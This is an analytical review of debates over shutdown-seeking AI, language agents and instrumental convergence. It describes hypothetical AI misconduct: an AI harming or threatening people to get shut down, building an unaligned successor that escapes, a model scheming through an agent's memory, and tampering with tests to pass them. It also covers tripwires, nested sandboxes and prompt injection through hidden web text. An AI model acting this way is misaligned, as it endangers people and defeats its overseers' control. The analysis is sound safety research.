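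One commenter found a gap in this argument. Because people can switch an AI back on, an AI that wants to stay off has a reason to disempower them before it shuts down. By the reasoning about paperclips, even a small chance of being switched back on would matter to it. Goldstein and Robinson had suggested that AIs seeking permanent shutdown might be *less* inclined to entrench themselves, and kept this suggestion in the published article.

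"Shutdown-Seeking AI" suggests that the largest benefit of such an AI may be that it acts as a tripwire. Someone ordinarily has to watch a deployed AI for signs of hacking or other dangerous abilities. A shutdown-seeking AI would reveal a new ability, because it would first use it to switch itself off.

### The argument about who said it first

A commenter, Christopher King, believed someone had proposed this before, though he wasn't sure who was first. He added that the proposal did nothing to limit the AI's side effects. The writer Gwern Branwen agreed that the idea was old, said the draft's own citations indicated as much, and saw nothing particularly new or good in this version of it. Most of his comment was about how the proposal would apply to models that people copy and modify.

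Goldstein replied that Soares and his co-authors, whom the draft cites, had considered shutdown-seeking agents only briefly before dismissing them. He asked whether Gwern could point to other work. Gwern answered, "No, I haven't bothered to track the idea because it's not useful."

This annoyed Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, Goldstein's co-author on two other fellowship papers. He called it an "epistemic train wreck" to keep saying that earlier work exists but refuse to produce it, and he wanted readers to vote such comments down. Habryka defended Gwern, who had discussed the details at length. Habryka himself remembered people talking about shutdown-seeking AI for about a decade, often in discussions of how to limit an AI's side effects. But most of it was in "random comment threads", under many different names, and he had no link. Gwern apologized for not having a photographic memory and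 said he kept careful references only for good ideas. He did name research he thought more promising, which uses causal diagrams to work out when a training method will produce agents that tamper with their own rewards.

Kirk-Giannini then explained that when he referees for a journal and suspects a paper is derivative, it is his job to find the published work that already contains the idea. If he can't find it, he doesn't make the criticism. He reasoned that if the experts don't know of a source, they will benefit from having one to cite, even if somebody once published the idea somewhere obscure. He also wouldn't count his own earlier discussions of the idea with colleagues, because private conversations aren't part of what a research community knows.

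There is a good case for the forum's looser standard. Forum readers have to decide which of many proposals deserve an hour, and someone who has watched an idea fail several times can help them decide even without remembering where it failed. People seldom write papers about ideas they have dropped, so a critic who has to cite a paper is at a disadvantage against the proposals that others found too weak to write up. Kirk-Giannini's comparison with private conversation is also imperfect, because old comment threads are public, even if almost nobody can find them.

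Goldstein's question was fair, and it had an answer. The referee's rule lets other people check the result. "This has been proposed before" may mean the same proposal or a similar one with different faults, and no one can tell which without the earlier text. The rule also protects newcomers, who cannot answer an appeal to someone else's memory.

### What earlier writers had proposed

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had analysed agents that want to be switched off, but only as a fault to avoid. They imagined an agent with two utility functions. One covers its ordinary goals and applies if nobody presses the shutdown button, while the other rewards shutting down and applies if somebody does. Let v be the value of an action for the ordinary goals, p the probability that someone presses the button after it, and c the utility of shutting down once they have. The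 expected utility of the action is then

EU = (1 − p) × v + p × c.

Suppose that, if nobody presses the button, an agent gets a value of 10 from honest work and 8 from picking a fight. If someone does press it, the agent gets c either way. The chance of a press is 10% if the agent works and 60% if it fights. The expected value of working is then 9 + 0.1c and that of fighting is 3.2 + 0.6c, so the agent picks the fight once c is above 11.6. Soares and colleagues prove that for any action that makes a press more likely, even one that is otherwise worse for the agent, the agent will take it if c is high enough. They therefore wanted to set c so that the agent would be indifferent to the button.

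An agent that values only shutdown is the extreme case. It has no ordinary goals to weigh, so it picks whatever makes shutdown most likely. Goldstein and Robinson rely on this when they make useful work the agent's surest way to get shut down. Goldstein was right that Soares and colleagues had not explored such a design in any depth.

The better precedent is *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016). They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment, and a variant that knows its environment from the start. In their model, an agent dies when it stops observing and acting, and its reward is zero from then on. An agent whose rewards are all positive therefore does better to stay alive. They proved that if the variant's rewards are all negative, it will take any available action that leads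 to certain death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change how a learning agent behaves, but here, shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

Martin and colleagues then proposed using this as a tripwire. An agent with a drive to destroy itself would do so once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became superintelligent. Unlike other tripwires, they noted, this one doesn't require someone to spell out a forbidden condition that a clever agent may get around. They also warned that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

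So the benefit that Goldstein and Robinson thought might be the largest had been described in print seven years earlier. They cite that paper only for the link between negative rewards and seeking shutdown, not where they describe the tripwire. Gwern's remark about their citations was correct, but Goldstein's answer dealt only with Soares and colleagues. Nobody in the argument mentioned the other paper, although it was in the draft's bibliography.

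A forum post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (Zhang, 2023), also proposed an AI that wants to shut itself down and can do so by solving a "tripwire problem". It appeared on 19 May 2023, twelve days before the date the Center gives for the draft. Mr. Meeseeks is a cartoon character who longs to stop existing. Zhang wanted the problem to be too hard for the AI at its normal level of ability, so that it would get on with its assigned task, but easy enough that it would solve the problem and shut down well before it became dangerous. There could be several such problems, each for a different ability, and one might be visible only to an AI that understood its own situation.

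The two proposals are nearly the same, and they appeared so close together that the authors probably arrived at them separately. But *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* gives the AI a second goal, doing the task for its own sake. Goldstein and Robinson's AI does the task only to reach the button.

Goldstein and Robinson added the bargain, in which an AI with no other goal works in return for access to its off-button, and the argument about entrenchment, neither of which is in these earlier texts. They also gave a reason to prefer their design to the indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues: a designer can easily reward shutdown in training, but would struggle to instil the exact balance between two goals that indifference requires. These are real contributions, but others had already had the underlying idea, so Goldstein and Robinson overstated the novelty of their work when they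 called it "a new AI safety approach".

The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, divides the credit similarly. He names Martin and colleagues "and especially" Goldstein and Robinson as the closest earlier work, and mentions both that an AI might use dangerous abilities to reach the button and that it could be offered access in exchange for tasks. His paper supports Kirk-Giannini's point that a written source helps the next person. So does the post by Zhang, a forum user who wasn't sure whether anyone had proposed the idea and posted it to avoid spending too long on something already covered. A commenter there had thought of it before, as had one under Goldstein and Robinson's draft, but neither had left anything that others could find, so people kept reinventing it.

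Neither standard worked well in this case. The forum's veterans correctly remembered that the ideas were old but couldn't help the authors correct the record. The journal's referees didn't catch the claim to a new approach, even though the paper cited its own closest precedent.

### Harm as a way to the off-switch

One commenter set aside whether the idea was original and thought that an AI trying very hard to get people to shut it down would try to anger them. The commenter argued that on difficult work, such as automating alignment research, the AI could fail catastrophically far more easily than it could succeed. The commenter compared such an AI to people who provoke the police into shooting them, and saw no compelling reason for it to stop at threats if doing harm would work better. Another reader said that arranging to kill thousands of people would certainly get the AI switched off.

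One participant replied that any AI whose goals depend on what people do might threaten them. The commenter answered with an AI that wants to make staples and threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a staples factory. People would try to switch that AI off, which would stop it from making staples, so it has a reason not to make the threat. A shutdown-seeking AI has no such reason, because people would defend themselves by switching it off, which is what it wants. They would also find it easier to give in to the shutdown-seeking AI, because switching it off ends the danger, while anyone who pays the staple-making AI has to trust it to stop.

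Soares and colleagues had made the same objection in 2015. They wrote that an agent that wanted to be shut down strongly enough, but couldn't press the button itself, might carry out "intentionally harmful actions" to convince its programmers to press it. In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson described this as a worry about manipulation. They replied that an AI that manipulated people would merely shut itself down, and the developers could start again with another. This reply leaves out whatever the AI did to persuade people. Goldstein and Robinson addressed intentional harm only in a footnote, where they suggested giving the AI the goal of a "happy" shutdown and an aversion to a "sad" one, with a button for each, so that people could threaten it in return.

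In the published article, Goldstein and Robinson give a fuller answer. They now accept that the AI might behave in the most annoying or dangerous ways possible to get people to shut it down. They treat this as a sign that the developers have built its surroundings badly, and say that the shutdown goal lets the developers fail safely and try again. In their example, an AI meant to make cute pictures of animals starts making disturbing ones. Its developers could respond with a "slow shutdown", leaving it enough computing power to keep running but not enough to cause trouble. The AI would then do better to make the cute pictures. They argue that the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that nobody can design suitable surroundings.

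This works for disturbing pictures, where the first failure does little harm, but it doesn't help with an AI whose first failure kills thousands of people. A slow shutdown also requires people to hold out against a threat the AI may still be able to carry out. In a footnote they credit to a reviewer, the authors suggest that if people notice an AI trying to disempower humanity, they can let it shut down immediately. An AI that expected this would have a reason to start trying. One participant in the forum thread had recommended a similar policy, switching the AI off at the first plausible threat, which has the same drawback.

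Conitzer has a better answer, which is to put the AI inside two sandboxes, one within the other. Developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, and put the shutdown button between them. Any ability that would worry the developers should give the AI an easy way out of the inner sandbox. If they fear manipulation, for example, they could give the AI access to the button for solving a puzzle about what other people are thinking, and make the puzzle easier than manipulating a real person. An AI that could frighten people into switching it off would then have no need to, because it could press the button itself.

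Conitzer also sets out assumptions under which this arrangement would guarantee that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. He describes an AI by a list of its ability levels. For every dangerous list, there must be a lower one that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Before developers build the dangerous AI, they must try out one that falls between the two lists. That AI must go straight to the button, and people must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and gives the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof. He worries, among other things, that developers whose AI keeps switching itself off will strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI does its work again.

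### From draft to journal article

*Philosophical Studies* accepted the article on 30 December 2023, seven months after the draft. The main change is a new treatment of harmful behaviour. Although this resembles what commenters had said, the same warning was in *Corrigibility*, and the authors thank the journal's editor, its anonymous reviewers and two colleagues, but no one from the forums.

The reviewers and the commenters noticed some of the same problems. One reviewer suggested that an AI might consider itself identical to all its copies and try to destroy the world to make sure they all ended. Gwern had asked in the thread which copies would count. The article also has a new passage on whether a shutdown-seeking AI would try especially hard to acquire dangerous abilities, since it needs them to reach the button. Zhang had listed this among the possible flaws of the tripwire. Goldstein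 and Robinson reply that such abilities are useful for most goals, so other AIs would want them too, and that a shutdown-seeking AI would use them only to shut down.

The argument about precedents didn't visibly change the article. Its bibliography lists the same fifteen works as the draft's, and the passage on tripwires still doesn't cite Martin and colleagues. The authors also didn't adopt a friendly reader's suggestion that the abstract hint at how the tripwires work. Comments may have influenced the section on harm, but it is hard to find anything else in the article that must have come from the forum.

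### Wei Dai on the field's view of philosophers

Kirk-Giannini thought the thread showed something wrong with LessWrong as a whole. Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory on the forums since their early years, later explained alignment researchers' attitude toward academic philosophy. He thinks they took from Yudkowsky the belief that academic philosophers are not very good at their jobs. On this view, philosophical problems are not that hard, and alignment researchers can solve them along the way. Dai agrees that academic philosophy has troubles but considers the problems difficult. He compares an AI company without professional philosophers to one trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists.

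Kosoy disagreed strongly. She thought philosophers had lacked the tools that theoretical computer science now supplies, not that they were exceptionally bad at their work. Another commenter blamed slow publication and the pursuit of prestige, and thought it was easier to teach alignment researchers philosophy than to get established philosophers to change what they work on.

Some of what Gwern wrote fits Dai's description. He said he enjoyed recent papers on language models "as academics finally catch up" with what hobbyists had been doing for years. But Zhang had posted nearly the same proposal to the same forum in the same month, without an academic's name on it, which allows a rough comparison. Readers there were sceptical too. One argued at length that anyone able to instil a safe wish for shutdown could simply align the AI instead, and that a clever AI would refuse to work under what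 was in effect a threat. Nobody scolded Zhang for repeating an old idea. However, Zhang had admitted at the outset that the idea might not be new, whereas Goldstein and Robinson had announced a new approach. That difference could explain their sharper reception just as well as prejudice against philosophers could.

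## The complaint that the papers ignored how AI systems are built: the dispute over language agents

After one sentence on whether shutdown-seeking AI was an old idea, Gwern spent several paragraphs on whether it made sense for real systems. He thought proposals of this kind assume a single, lasting agent that runs on one computer, does one computation at a time and never alters itself. He wrote that this had not been true of real systems for a while and was becoming less true. Goldstein replied by citing another fellowship paper, which he and Kirk-Giannini had written about the kind of program Gwern described. The argument then turned to whether they had understood such programs.

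### What "itself" would mean

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Each prediction takes one run through the model, called a forward pass. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and a program like AutoGPT calls the model over and over, feeding earlier output back in.

Gwern asked which of these things a shutdown-seeking AutoGPT should switch off. A forward pass ends by itself once it has produced a prediction, before the prediction has any effect. If AutoGPT's own code is running but no copy of the model is computing, it is unclear whether the agent is off. Erasing every copy of the weights would be more thorough, but a program that rents the model over the internet may have no way to do that.

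Developers also compress models, average them with other models, or train them further for a new job, and Gwern asked whether each result would still be the same AI. A model that writes code might train a new model as part of a task, and the new one might not have the goal of shutting down. He expected selection to favour versions without that goal even if nobody tried to remove it, and he was sure people would try hard to do so.

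He also doubted that Goldstein and Robinson could instil the goal by rewarding button presses in training. His counterexample was Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on tasks involving text, images and games. He argued that such a network would learn to press the button only in the one environment where pressing it was rewarded. In any other environment, it would immediately detect the difference and have no reason to look for a button.

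Goldstein agreed that AutoGPT was an important example. He felt better about "generative agents", a related kind of program that keeps its memories in a text file. One could tell such an agent in plain English that its goal is to shut down, and count it as off once it stopped adding to the file. He thought an agent with human-level general intelligence would have some idea of what counted as itself, and that one could define shutdown in terms of that idea. He agreed that existing models probably had no such idea. He also expected an AI building a successor to worry about alignment just as people do, and so to make the successor seek shutdown too.

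None of this satisfied Gwern. He argued that an agent can act on a memory file that never changes, for example by writing a script that breaks into other computers and copies the agent onto them. If someone locks the file, the agent can keep the same notes in working memory. He also saw no fact of the matter about which variants of an AI belong to its self. One could tell the AI to include anything that would do harm if left running, but an AI that could apply this rule reliably would already have solved a harder problem than shutdown. An AI's wish to switch itself off also gives it no reason to care what another AI does afterwards.

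Another commenter described how this could go wrong. People ask a shutdown-seeking AI for software that can automate alignment research, and promise it the shutdown button in return. The easiest way for the AI to deliver may be to build an assistant with its own goals and keep it under control until people have checked it. The AI then gets the button and shuts down, and the assistant starts trying to escape.

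Gwern had the better of this exchange. Goldstein and Robinson's draft had offered another definition, on which an AI shuts down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. That is easy to measure on one machine, but with many machines someone has to decide which computing counts as the AI's. People who want to switch an AI off face the same question, but they can list the processes they mean to stop. An AI that *seeks* shutdown needs that list as part of its goal, and in Gwern's examples the list goes out of date as soon as the AI acts. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, argues more generally that their identity, continuity and persistence are unstable. It recommends measuring these properties before, during and after deployment, whereas Goldstein was relying on the AI to have a settled idea of itself.

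### How a language agent works

The paper that Goldstein cited, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023), starts from an existing design. Its main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues had built earlier that year. (This is not the Peter Park who worked with Goldstein on deception.) Each character is a language agent. It has a growing text file called a memory stream and a short written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals.

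The program runs each character through a cycle:

- It describes the character's surroundings in ordinary sentences and adds them to the memory stream.
- The stream soon gets too long to use whole, so the program asks the language model, a version of GPT-3.5, to score memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones.
- From time to time it asks the model for broader conclusions about the character's values and relationships, and stores those too.
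- It asks the model for a plan for the day, based on the selected memories, and lets the model revise the plan as things happen.

One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day canvassing, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

The language model alone could not have done this, because it keeps no memories between calls and can't carry out a long plan. The surrounding program makes both possible and determines how each stored sentence is used. A sentence counts as a goal because the program gives it to the model as something to plan for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a language agent's behavior can be predicted from its beliefs and desires, as a person's can. They leave open whether it really has beliefs, since their argument depends only on its behaving as if it did.

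### Three problems that plain English was meant to solve

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "reward misspecification" for rewarding the wrong thing, as the designers of the Lego-stacking system did. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, designers rewarded a system for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets forever, and it never finished the race. With a language agent, a designer can write "Try to win the race". The model can interpret that instruction, so the agent has no reason to circle the lagoon.

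Even with the right reward, a system may learn the wrong goal, because what its designers wanted usually appeared alongside something else during training. This is called goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained a system to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it pursued keys as well as chests. A language agent with information about what keys are for should collect only as many as it needs. In another experiment, a system trained to find a yellow diagonal line tended to choose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, but people can tell a language agent which one matters.

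The remaining problem is that nobody can tell a neural network's reasons from its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that this is still true of the model inside a language agent. They compare the model to a human brain, whose neurons are also hard to interpret, though we can explain people's actions well enough by their reasons. A language agent's goals and plans are sentences in a file, so an overseer can check them for danger, and a weaker AI could automate the check.

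The examples about keys and races are persuasive, and one forum reader who gave GPT-4 the problem of the chests reported that it took only the keys it needed. But the paper contains evidence against its own first two claims. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate reward misspecification with training by human approval, in which people's ratings of a model's answers become its reward. They report that language models trained this way tend to flatter their users. They cite InstructGPT as a case of goal misgeneralization because its developers wanted helpful answers to harmless questions, but it explained how to steal without getting caught. Every language agent they discuss is built around a model of this kind. Writing the goal in English removes the reward function from the outer program, but the model inside that program was already trained with one.

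### From ten per cent to about one

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantified their argument using the method of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the case for catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it. Four steps remain once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and multiplying their probabilities gives the chance that people then lose control of it with catastrophic results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that language agents should lower this chance by about a factor of ten, and worked through two examples.

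| Step | Carlsmith | Smaller cuts | Larger cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI that may seek it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| This goes far enough to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
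| Chance of catastrophe, given AGI | about 10% | about 1.9% | about 0.05% |

The smaller cuts reduce the risk by a factor of about five and the larger ones by a factor of about two hundred. A factor of ten lies between them, but the authors don't derive it from either. They say they find precise probabilities difficult here and give the figures for concreteness.

There is a problem with multiplying the cuts. The revised numbers are supposed to allow for the chance that developers build something other than language agents. But each of the three cuts depends on the same two assumptions, that developers will use this design widely and that the stored text really governs what the agent does. If either is false, all three cuts fail together. Let q be the probability that both assumptions hold, and suppose that the larger cuts apply if they do and that Carlsmith's figures stand if they don't.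 Then

risk = q × 0.05% + (1 − q) × 9.9%.

At even odds, the risk falls only by half, to about 5%. To cut it tenfold, q would have to be about 0.9. With the smaller cuts, no value of q is enough. So the estimate requires great confidence in two assumptions that readers on the forums mostly doubted.

### Whether the text governs the model

Gwern objected that language agents "are the same thing" as Gato. Both use the same type of network, which learns by predicting what comes next in records of what agents have done. An online recipe, for instance, records a series of actions and observations that ends in a good meal. A model that learns to continue such texts learns to imitate agents that pursue rewards, even if no one writes the reward as a number. In 2020, he and a collaborator had got GPT-2, an early language model, to play chess by conditioning it on reward. He thought a system whose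 goal was written in English still counted as reinforcement learning.

Kirk-Giannini thought it obviously false that the Smallville characters were the same as Gato, and took the remark as proof that Gwern hadn't read the research. Gwern said he had. Kirk-Giannini said the important part was the structure around the model, which stores beliefs and desires in plain language and uses the model to act on them. Habryka, who had also read the paper, thought the important part was the model itself, since all the agency came from it. Kirk-Giannini called this disagreement productive because it addressed the paper's thesis, unlike Gwern's point about network types.

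Both sides were partly right. Two systems can contain the same network and differ greatly in how easy they are to oversee, because one may keep a readable record of its reasoning and the other may not. But such a record helps an overseer only if it doesn't leave out the reasoning that actually drives the system's behavior.

A reader on LessWrong tested the authors' claim that a program fixes the meaning of the text it stores by describing an agent whose program turns each task into its opposite before saving it and reverses the change when reading it back. Anyone who read the file literally would be badly misled. The authors replied that an overseer who knew the program could still translate the file, which is all that interpreting the agent requires. That is right if the reversal happens in code that people can read. But if the model itself came to use some phrase in a private sense, the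 translation would be in the weights, and the overseer would have to interpret them, which is the problem the paper was meant to avoid.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had foreseen a version of this worry. They imagined a future model, GPT-10, that develops its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead anyone. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it could follow a long scheme only by writing the scheme into the memory file, where people would see it. If doubts remained, developers could improve an agent's memory and tools while leaving its reasoning to GPT-4. Developers could also have GPT-4 rate how dangerous a stronger model's plans are, or let the agent act only when ten copies of the model recommended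 the same plan.

One commenter predicted that developers would make language agents powerful in one of two ways, and that either would undo this defence. They might train the underlying model by reinforcement learning on tasks, which would push it towards strange but effective moves and away from readable English. Or they might use much larger models that could work out from a prompt what sort of program was calling them. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine being GPT-4, receiving prompts from hundreds of thousands of people and forgetting each one. Occasionally, a prompt is about how somebody with certain beliefs would act. To manipulate a language agent, the model would have to realise that the agent had sent the prompt, form a plan, and store it where only the model could find it again.

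The commenter thought a capable model could do this. A prompt that lists the ideas the model would have tried first, and explains why each one failed, is a strong hint that copies of the model are running in a loop. The model also doesn't need to store its plan. If it would form the same plan whenever it saw a similar prompt, it only has to keep the prompts similar and work out the plan again each time.

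A reader on the EA Forum made a simpler objection, that companies already trained models on whole conversations and would soon train special versions to act as agents. Such training would in effect teach the model its purpose. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act and then left to itself differs from a language agent, and that "there are ways of setting up a language agent that are safer". The reader was willing to accept that, but pointed out that the paper also predicts that developers will choose this design. If they found models trained to act more useful or profitable, the lower estimate of risk would not follow.

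### New concepts and hostile text

A language model learns mostly from what people have written, so it may do badly with something nobody has written about. One commenter asked what would happen when the world changed and the model lacked a concept it needed. To the commenter, waiting for people to invent the concept, write about it and retrain the model seemed too slow to compete. Goldstein replied that new concepts arrive slowly enough for retraining to keep up. He thought keeping up with new facts was the harder problem, and that letting agents browse the web might help.

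A journal referee raised a similar concern, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered it at more length in the published article. They imagine a language agent in charge of a seabed-mining submarine, out of contact with people. It meets an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. They think the agent could reason about the creatures, if only as "new lifeforms". They admit there is a real danger that it would keep mining, but doubt that a human captain would do better. They expect it would still explain its choices in sentences that people could follow. Their claim that the agent could reason about the creatures is plausible. The comparison with a captain is less reassuring in a paper about AGI, because the same model might run every submarine in the fleet rather than just one.

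The same commenter also asked about security. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had worked on a scheme that resembled language agents in some ways, and had worried about attacks on the model at its core. The defences he proposed required substantial resources. Goldstein agreed that information security was important, but said its value didn't depend on whether one used language agents or agents trained on a reward.

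That reply misses what is special about language agents. Their goals, memories and whatever they read on a web page all reach the model as text. This lets an overseer read an agent's goals, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to write new ones. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent may be able to give it orders. Attacks on agents are now a research subject. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, describes a Google DeepMind paper that sorts them into six types, including commands hidden in the parts of a web page that people don't see.

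Finally, the commenter asked what would happen if language agents turned out as well as the authors hoped. Goldstein suggested that people and their language agents might end up in conflict with the successors of systems like Gato and GPT-4. So even he did not think a safe design would be enough if others built unsafe ones.

### The contest and the journal

Open Philanthropy set up its AI Worldviews Contest to find new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. On 30 September, Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it had received 135 submissions and awarded six of them prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. The paper on language agents was not among the winners.

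The judges were evidently willing to reward optimism. One winning entry put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% by default, and another argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe. Both are close in spirit to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. But fewer than one entry in twenty won a prize, and Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing differently. He also explained that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. The paper didn't stand out to this panel, which gave no public reasons for passing over it.

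*AI & Society* had published the article in August, and another philosopher, Inchul Yum, replied in 2024. Unlike the forum critics, Yum accepted that language agents would be easier to align, but argued that this was a problem because criminals and governments would find them easier to use too. Kirk-Giannini answered in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that his and Goldstein's claim concerned only people losing control of AI, and that they had set deliberate misuse aside. He also thought Yum had made the wrong comparison. Many of the harms Yum listed, such as wider surveillance, would come from ordinary progress in AI whether or not anyone solved alignment, and the list left out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. Kirk-Giannini's reply is sound on these points, but both philosophers assumed that language agents would be easier to align, which forum readers had disputed.

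Goldstein has since written about the other side of the question with two other philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne. They raise challenges to the idea that people will survive powerful AI by aligning it. One challenge is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals.

### Language agents since 2023

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right about which agents would spread. In early 2023, when the best-known language agents were a hobbyist program and a simulated town, they predicted that such agents would win because they would be more capable than their rivals and would take instructions in ordinary words. By 2026 people were using agents built on language models for programming, research and office work, and *Position* had mentioned their use in finance a year earlier.

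They were less successful in predicting how developers would improve these agents. They recommended research on language agents instead of reinforcement learning, which they thought might be added in separate modules for narrow skills. Developers have applied reinforcement learning heavily to the language model itself, rewarding it for completing tasks such as writing working software. The LessWrong commenter had predicted this, and the EA Forum reader had predicted it in outline.

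This most weakens the claim about reward misspecification. A user can still state a goal in English, and current models understand it far better than the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners could have. But a developer who rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests may teach it to pass them without writing a working program, such as by tampering with the tests. The model may then do the same when a user asks, in clear English, for a program that works.

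The claim about goal misgeneralization has held up better in the paper's own examples. Nobody now expects a good language agent to hoard keys because keys were scarce in training. But those examples all concern whether an agent understands its goal. InstructGPT presumably understood that it was explaining theft. A model can understand an instruction and still have picked up tendencies in training that lead it to do something else.

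Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were partly right about interpretability. Agents do write out plans and reasoning in ordinary language, and developers use other models to check them, much as the paper suggested GPT-4 might. But researchers studying whether written reasoning reflects what a model does have found that it is often informative and sometimes omits or misstates what led to an action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of early evidence for this but set it aside, partly because they had tried and failed to reproduce it with GPT-4. That failure was weak evidence for a claim about every future language agent. An overseer can treat an agent's stored text as evidence of what it is trying to do, but can't assume that the text captures all of its goals.

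Their defence against a scheming model has weakened most over time. It relied on the model having no information that it was part of an agent, but developers now train models for that role and describe their tools in the prompt. Models also now do much of what the program used to do. In Smallville, the program controlled when a character reflected and planned, whereas a model trained to reason at length can do both without separate instructions.

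Some researchers still want the program to do more. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues for starting from a template, drawn from psychology or older AI methods, that specifies a set of functions and how they interact. The paper on language agents would apply better to a system like this, because people could see which part of the program was using each piece of text. It would apply best if developers also did not train the underlying model for the role. Kirk-Giannini's more modest claim, that there are safer ways to set up a language agent, may well be true of such a system. The larger claim in the language agents paper's title also requires developers to choose such a system over agents that they have found they can improve by reinforcement learning.

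## Whether models of ideal agents say anything about trained systems

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote about existing programs, while J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* is about a hypothetical machine whose desires are unknown. Gallow used this machine to test Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous whatever it wanted. Some of his critics replied that real systems don't get their goals at random. The same objection counts against the best-known theorems supporting Bostrom's view, and their lead author now accepts it.

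### A superintelligence that could want anything

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, so nobody should expect a superintelligence to want what people want. Instrumental convergence is supposed to make it dangerous whatever its goal. An agent that cared only about the digits of pi could use people as raw material and might see them as a threat. Bostrom concludes, with hedges, that the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

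Gallow grants much of this for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that, unless her designers take care, her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He mentions but sets aside the doubts that software can do useful work without wanting anything and that an AI trained for a task will probably want to do that task. He asks whether catastrophe would be likely if Bostrom were right about such an agent's desires.

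Gallow then distinguishes the claim that Sia would find power, technology and resources useful if she had them from the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue them. Bostrom conflates the two. Gallow might find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and might well fail. People who say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources may mean either claim, but only the second predicts what the AI will do.

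Some people suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence could get such things with few drawbacks. He answered that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what has few drawbacks for Sia without knowing her desires. That may be right about time and effort, but it doesn't apply to the chance of failure, which presumably falls as an agent becomes more capable.

To make the question exact, Gallow gives every possible history of the world, W, a number D(W) for how well it satisfies Sia. A random draw of her desires meets three conditions:

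- All histories have the same expected value.
- A history is as likely to be a given amount better than this average as the same amount worse.
- The value of one history carries no information about the value of any other.

A commenter suspected that no probability distribution could meet these conditions. But Gallow assumes a finite number of histories, so drawing each value independently from the same bell curve meets them.

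Sia, Gallow's ideal agent, chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that when she compares any two complete plans, she is equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to prefer a plan to survive than a plan to die. Some options become more likely than others only when she has three or more plans to choose from, or when an act leaves her with further choices.

### Where the best outcome lies

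Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and Sia's desires give each a value at random. She can choose an act that gets her a, or one that lets her choose between b and c later. Each outcome is equally likely to be the one she likes best, so there is a two-in-three chance that the second act lets her get it. Someone who knows nothing about her desires should therefore bet that she will choose the second act.

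The advantage comes from being able to choose. If the second act led to a coin toss between b and c, its expected utility would be (b + c)/2, which is as likely to be below a as above it. If it let Sia choose among nine outcomes, the best of those nine and a would be one of the nine 90% of the time. In Gallow's own example, Sia can take a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With many prizes to come, she will almost certainly wait on the first day.

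| What the second act leads to | Probability that Sia prefers it to getting a for certain |
|---|---|
| A coin toss between b and c | 50% |
| A choice between b and c | 67% |
| A choice among nine outcomes | 90% |
| A one-in-six chance of destruction, and otherwise a choice between b and c | 65% |

The last row assumes that the value Sia places on each outcome, including her own destruction, is drawn at random from a bell curve. She is then as likely to welcome her destruction as to dislike it, so the risk hardly deters her.

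Chance matters more when Sia has three or more acts. Suppose two acts each have a known outcome and a third leads to a coin toss between two other outcomes. An average of two random values tends to be less extreme than a single one, so the coin toss is less often the best or worst of the three. If the values are drawn from a bell curve, Sia picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the other acts about 35%.

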